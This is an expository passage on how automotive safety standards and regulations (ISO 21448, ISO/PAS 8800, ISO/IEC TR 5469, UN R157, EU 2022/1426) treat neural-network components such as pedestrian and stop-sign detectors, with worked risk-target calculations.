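Developers can't isolate the safety channel's effect from crash totals, so they need evidence about its individual parts. Several recent documents describe the evidence needed when one of those parts is a neural network. None of them forbids, for example, a frozen network in the safety channel that detects pedestrians in camera images and passes their positions to a fixed braking rule, but the developers of such a detector must still prove a great deal about it.

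### From an acceptable risk to a test target

Under ISO 21448, a missed pedestrian counts as a functional insufficiency if the detector worked as designed. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the steps that follow. The developers rate severity and controllability, and if both are above zero, they have to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. They can base the criterion on any of four principles:

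- **GAMAB** (French for "globally at least as good"): the system is at least as safe overall as what it replaces.
- **Positive risk balance:** the system prevents more harm than it adds.
- **ALARP** ("as low as reasonably practicable"): developers keep reducing the risk until further reductions would be unreasonably costly.
- **MEM** ("minimum endogenous mortality"): the system adds very little to the lowest death rate that people face anyway.

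The positive risk balance and ALARP principles can lead to different conclusions. A safety channel that prevents ten deaths and causes one by braking needlessly has a positive risk balance. Under ALARP, its developers would still have to remove the needless braking if they could do so cheaply.

An acceptance criterion applies to the whole car, so the developers translate it into validation targets, which are measurable goals for each class of scenario. Suppose the criterion allows one severe pedestrian injury in 10 million hours, a pedestrian is in the car's path once in 100 hours, and half of all missed pedestrians suffer a severe injury. If the safety channel has to meet the criterion without help from the main channel, the highest tolerable probability of a miss is

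$$p = \frac{10^{-7}}{0.01 \cdot 0.5} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

or one miss in 50,000 encounters. At the 5% risk used earlier for BMW's target, demonstrating this takes about 150,000 encounters without a miss.

Dividing the target by scenario matters because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 5,000 in the dark, and a tenth of encounters happen in the dark. It then misses about one in 34,000 overall, more than the target allows. If only 1% of the test encounters were in the dark, the measured average would be one in 84,000, and the detector would seem to pass. Developers who test separately in the dark will find the problem. They can then meet the target by improving the detector or limiting the car to daylight.

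ISO 21448 provides a procedure for setting the target, but the developers have to choose the numbers and defend them.

### An argument in place of a complete specification

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the car industry's own document on AI components. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned checker is within its scope.

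The specification adapts ISO 26262 for hardware faults and bugs, and ISO 21448 for wrong outputs from a network that works as designed. It doesn't list methods that would make a network safe enough. According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for such detailed requirements. Each project instead has to build an assurance argument, a safety case like SMIRK's.

For the pedestrian detector, the work would proceed roughly as follows:

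1. The developers define the input space, meaning the roads, weather and lighting the detector has to handle and the format of the images it receives.
2. They write safety requirements for the detector. Each one must trace back to a requirement on the wider system, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of error.
3. They specify the training and test data, analyse what it lacks, and link each data requirement to a safety requirement.
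4. They justify the choice of network and add measures against its remaining errors, such as a second sensor or a monitor.
5. They test the detector alone and then as part of the larger system, with pass/fail criteria for every test.
6. They monitor it on the road. If they retrain it, the new version needs approval before release.

The developers define the conditions in which the detector must work and how often it may be wrong, so they never have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This gets around the missing specification that Salay and Czarnecki struggled with, but it makes the whole safety case depend on whether the test data represents those conditions.

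The specification also requires the developers to report the detector's known weaknesses to the team responsible for the wider system. If the detector fails in heavy rain, that team has to respond, perhaps by lowering the car's speed or relying on radar.

### Work products for a stop-sign detector

The British standards body BSI published a worked example, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Its author is a safety researcher at the University of York, not the journalist who interviewed Jensen Huang. The network in the example detects stop signs rather than pedestrians, but a pedestrian detector would need the same kinds of documents:

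| Work product | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report no false stop sign in over 99% of frames; place signs within 1.2 metres |
| Requirements for the network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, in all listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs |
| Data requirements | Images like those from the car's camera; only signs used in the UK; the whole sign inside each labelled box; equal numbers of each sign; every viable combination of conditions |
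| Data sets | About 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign from German roads, with 20% kept for internal tests; a separate verification set made by other people |
| Development log | Reasons for choosing a YOLO detector, starting from the weights of a truck's network, and selecting one of many trained candidates |
| Verification results | The precision target holds up to a haze level of 0.5 |

An assessor can trace a missed sign back to a requirement on the data, which answers part of the complaint that nobody can trace a network's development. In the example, the developers also corrected their data by removing signs that British roads don't use and adding synthetic images of heavy rain when they found too few.

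A traceable chain of requirements can still have gaps. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90. It meets the requirement for the network but misses the safety requirement of 95%. Hawkins tells developers to justify that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, so with these numbers they would probably have to raise it.

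The requirement for 95% of frames has a more serious gap. A detector can meet it by recognising 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never recognising the twentieth. If a car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles, such a detector misses 25 of them completely. Another detector with the same score might fail to recognise each sign in an occasional frame but miss no sign completely. A pedestrian detector in a safety channel therefore needs a requirement for each encounter as well as for each frame.

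The six listed conditions have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. With 43 kinds of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, more than there are images in the original data. Some combinations can't occur and synthetic images can fill others, but the developers then have to show that the synthetic images are realistic and what density of real fog a haze level of 0.5 represents.

Checking that the data is complete would be harder for pedestrians than for road signs. British law lists every road sign and specifies its appearance, so developers can check that their data contains each one, but no such list exists for people. SMIRK's filter rejected a construction worker because the training data contained none, and a team that had not thought of construction workers could have met all its own data requirements without including any.

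### AI inside the safety function and outside it

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as ISO/IEC TR 5469, is a technical report for all industries. It describes methods and contains no binding requirements. India adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help develop safety functions.

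It sorts uses of AI into levels according to their effect on the safety function. The definitions come from the report, and the car examples apply them to designs like those described earlier:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make automated decisions | A pedestrian detector that triggers the safety channel's brakes |
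| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera for diagnosis |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development; B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, B2 if it can't | A tool that helps engineers write the braking program (B1) |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A main-channel network whose bad plans the checker has to stop |
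| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A voice assistant on an isolated part of the computer |

A main-channel network is at level C because it determines how often the safety channel has to act. If a conventional safety channel fails once in 1,000 interventions and the main channel needs an intervention every 1,000 hours, the car has one unprotected failure in a million hours. If a retrained main channel needs an intervention every 100 hours, that rate rises tenfold even though the safety channel has not changed.

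The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. One component can contain technology from several classes. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the software libraries that run a network are an example of Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

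The level and class together determine what developers can do. Class II technology is acceptable at every level, including A1, if it meets an appropriate set of requirements. The report identifies no such set for Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, existing methods suffice for every class. Levels A to C also allow training only before installation, so networks in both the main channel and the safety channel would have to be frozen.

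Whether the pedestrian detector belongs in the safety channel then depends on whether it is Class II or Class III. A network's type does not determine its class. A small network that turns distance and speed into a braking request might even qualify as Class I if engineers can analyse and verify all its weights. For the pedestrian detector, the developers need evidence that their additional methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Premise 5 of the argument for exclusion concerns the same issue, since it holds that no other evidence gives as much confidence as a specification and a reviewable program.

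The report suggests statistical evidence for this purpose. Tests can support a confidence interval for the error rate if the test data is similar enough to what the system will meet in use, but they can't establish a hard upper limit.

#### A conventional safety function around the AI

Using a conventional safety function can make it unnecessary to determine the network's class. The report describes non-AI fallbacks and supervisors much like those discussed earlier. It also warns that overly simple output limits can make the AI behave like the limiter itself and bring no benefit.

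The monitor that triggers the fallback may also use AI, but the developers then have to justify the choice by considering how independent the monitor is of the system it watches. The report suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. A learned monitor can therefore be useful even though it needs to be checked itself, but adding a second network isn't enough on its own.

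*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the report to refuelling ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the paper's AI system forecasts how the gas will spread so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional system stops refuelling when the measured concentration reaches the level at which hydrogen can burn. If the forecast is wrong, operators may react unnecessarily, but the shutdown still works.

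They place the forecast at level D. Level C might fit better, because the forecast is meant to reduce how often the shutdown is needed, and the report's example of level C is a change in the demand on a safety system. The difference matters because only level D would let the AI continue learning during use.

The shutdown can be simple because a sensor measures the danger directly. No sensor can directly measure whether an object is a pedestrian. Flehmig and colleagues point out that if the AI's task were to interpret images, a conventional controller might not process the same data reliably. A conventional function in a car would instead have to detect solid obstacles of any kind, with the limits already described for the lidar checkers.

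### Drafts in progress

A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will succeed the technical report. According to BSI, functional safety specialists and AI specialists are writing it in a joint working group. The main change is that the series will contain requirements, which engineers are to use together with existing functional safety standards. DIN, the German standards body, lists these requirements as the subject of Part 1 on its project page *Artificial intelligence*.

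In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described ISO/IEC's series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* as a committee draft. The comment period for Part 3, which contains examples, had closed on 11 April.

ISO/PAS 8800 is also due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and dropped a plan to split it into two new specifications. It is now developing a series of full international standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for all kinds of AI. Later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Both Part 1 and Part 2 are at the registration stage, dated 7 October 2026, so the 2024 edition will probably remain the main reference for some time.

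According to ISO's summary, that edition concentrates on machine learning in general, not on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A separate technical report may help with practical use, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* gives 2 June 2026 as the project's start date.

### What the law requires

All these standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can use other methods, although an approval authority or a court may treat the standards as a measure of good practice. The law determines whether a car may be sold. In Europe, the manufacturer first needs type approval, an official confirmation that the design meets the rules.

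UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems, such as BMW's traffic-jam system, that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The manufacturer must document its safety concept for an independent audit, and approval includes track and road tests.

The regulation mentions redundancy with a separate system as one possible way to handle faults, alongside continuing with part of the system or switching the function off, but it does not prescribe a doer/checker/fallback architecture. It also says that a single perception error in a system that has not failed should not create a hazard. A car that relies solely on one detector to avoid hitting pedestrians would have difficulty meeting that provision, whether the detector is a camera-based neural network or hand-written code.

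Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Like the UN regulation, it requires a minimal risk manoeuvre and an assessment of the safety concept. It also requires reports on safety after the vehicles enter service and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, the part that TÜV SÜD reviewed for Mobileye. The manufacturer defines acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them, much as under ISO 21448. The regulation gives an indicative figure of one fatality per 10 million hours of operation.

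Neither regulation forbids neural networks in the main channel or the safety channel, and neither does the EU's AI Act. The Act classes AI safety components of vehicles as high-risk, but most of its requirements don't apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The UN has also been preparing a broader regulation on automated driving, and a working party approved the draft in January 2026. The draft relies mainly on audits and a safety case rather than a list of permitted technologies.

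An engineer who wants to keep networks out of the safety channel therefore can't cite a legal ban in these rules. But the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that the whole system is safe, and weak evidence for the detector could be enough for it to refuse.

### Who sets the detector's target?

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already derived performance targets for the AI component. They are right about its scope, since it leaves hazard and risk analysis to be done for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving systems.

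In BSI's example, the permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles comes from an earlier analysis of the vehicle, but Hawkins gives neither the number nor the calculation. He refers to ISO 26262 for that analysis, but an ASIL sets no error rate for software, so the developers need something like BMW's risk calculation.

This division of work makes sense because the detector's target depends on parts of the car that its developers may not control, so a document about a single component cannot specify it. In the earlier calculation, the safety channel could miss one pedestrian in 50,000. If two detectors with independent errors share that task and either can trigger the brakes, each may miss about one in 220. If they always miss the same pedestrians, each may still miss only one in 50,000.

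When the detector's developers report that it can't meet a requirement, the vehicle team can also revise the architecture or the operational design domain and issue a new target. This reasonably answers part of Werling and colleagues' objection, but ISO/PAS 8800 can't supply the hardest number in the calculation, which is how often the two detectors err together. A team could follow the specification carefully and still start from a target that is 200 times too lenient.

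### The dangerous error behind a QM label

Another problem with the earlier analysis is that a QM label may wrongly suggest that a component needs no safety work. In their hands-off driving example, Abbaspour and colleagues rate wrong activation on an ordinary road near a motorway as S2, E2 and C2. These ratings sum to 6, which gives QM, one short of ASIL A.

The label depends on both the error and how the car is used. If nobody can intervene, controllability becomes C3 and the same error reaches ASIL A. If the car also drives near such roads on most trips, exposure becomes E4 and the level rises to ASIL C. A team that moves the component from a supervised car into the safety channel of a driverless one therefore can't reuse the label.

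Danger arises when a company uses the QM label to decide which components to examine. ISO 21448 already provides a remedy, because whether developers must estimate the remaining risk does not depend on exposure. If the AI contributes to that risk, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend applying ISO/PAS 8800 as well.

Under the sample requirements, the component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, the 99% requirement permits 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit permits one.

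Even the stricter limit of one false classification in ten hours is not enough by itself to meet the example's risk target of one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, it allows one false classification per 1,000 kilometres, so the target is met only if no more than one false classification in 1,000 leads to such an event. The developers would need separate evidence for that. If a driverless car's safety channel relied on the same component to determine whether the car was still within its operational design domain, there would be no driver to keep that proportion low.
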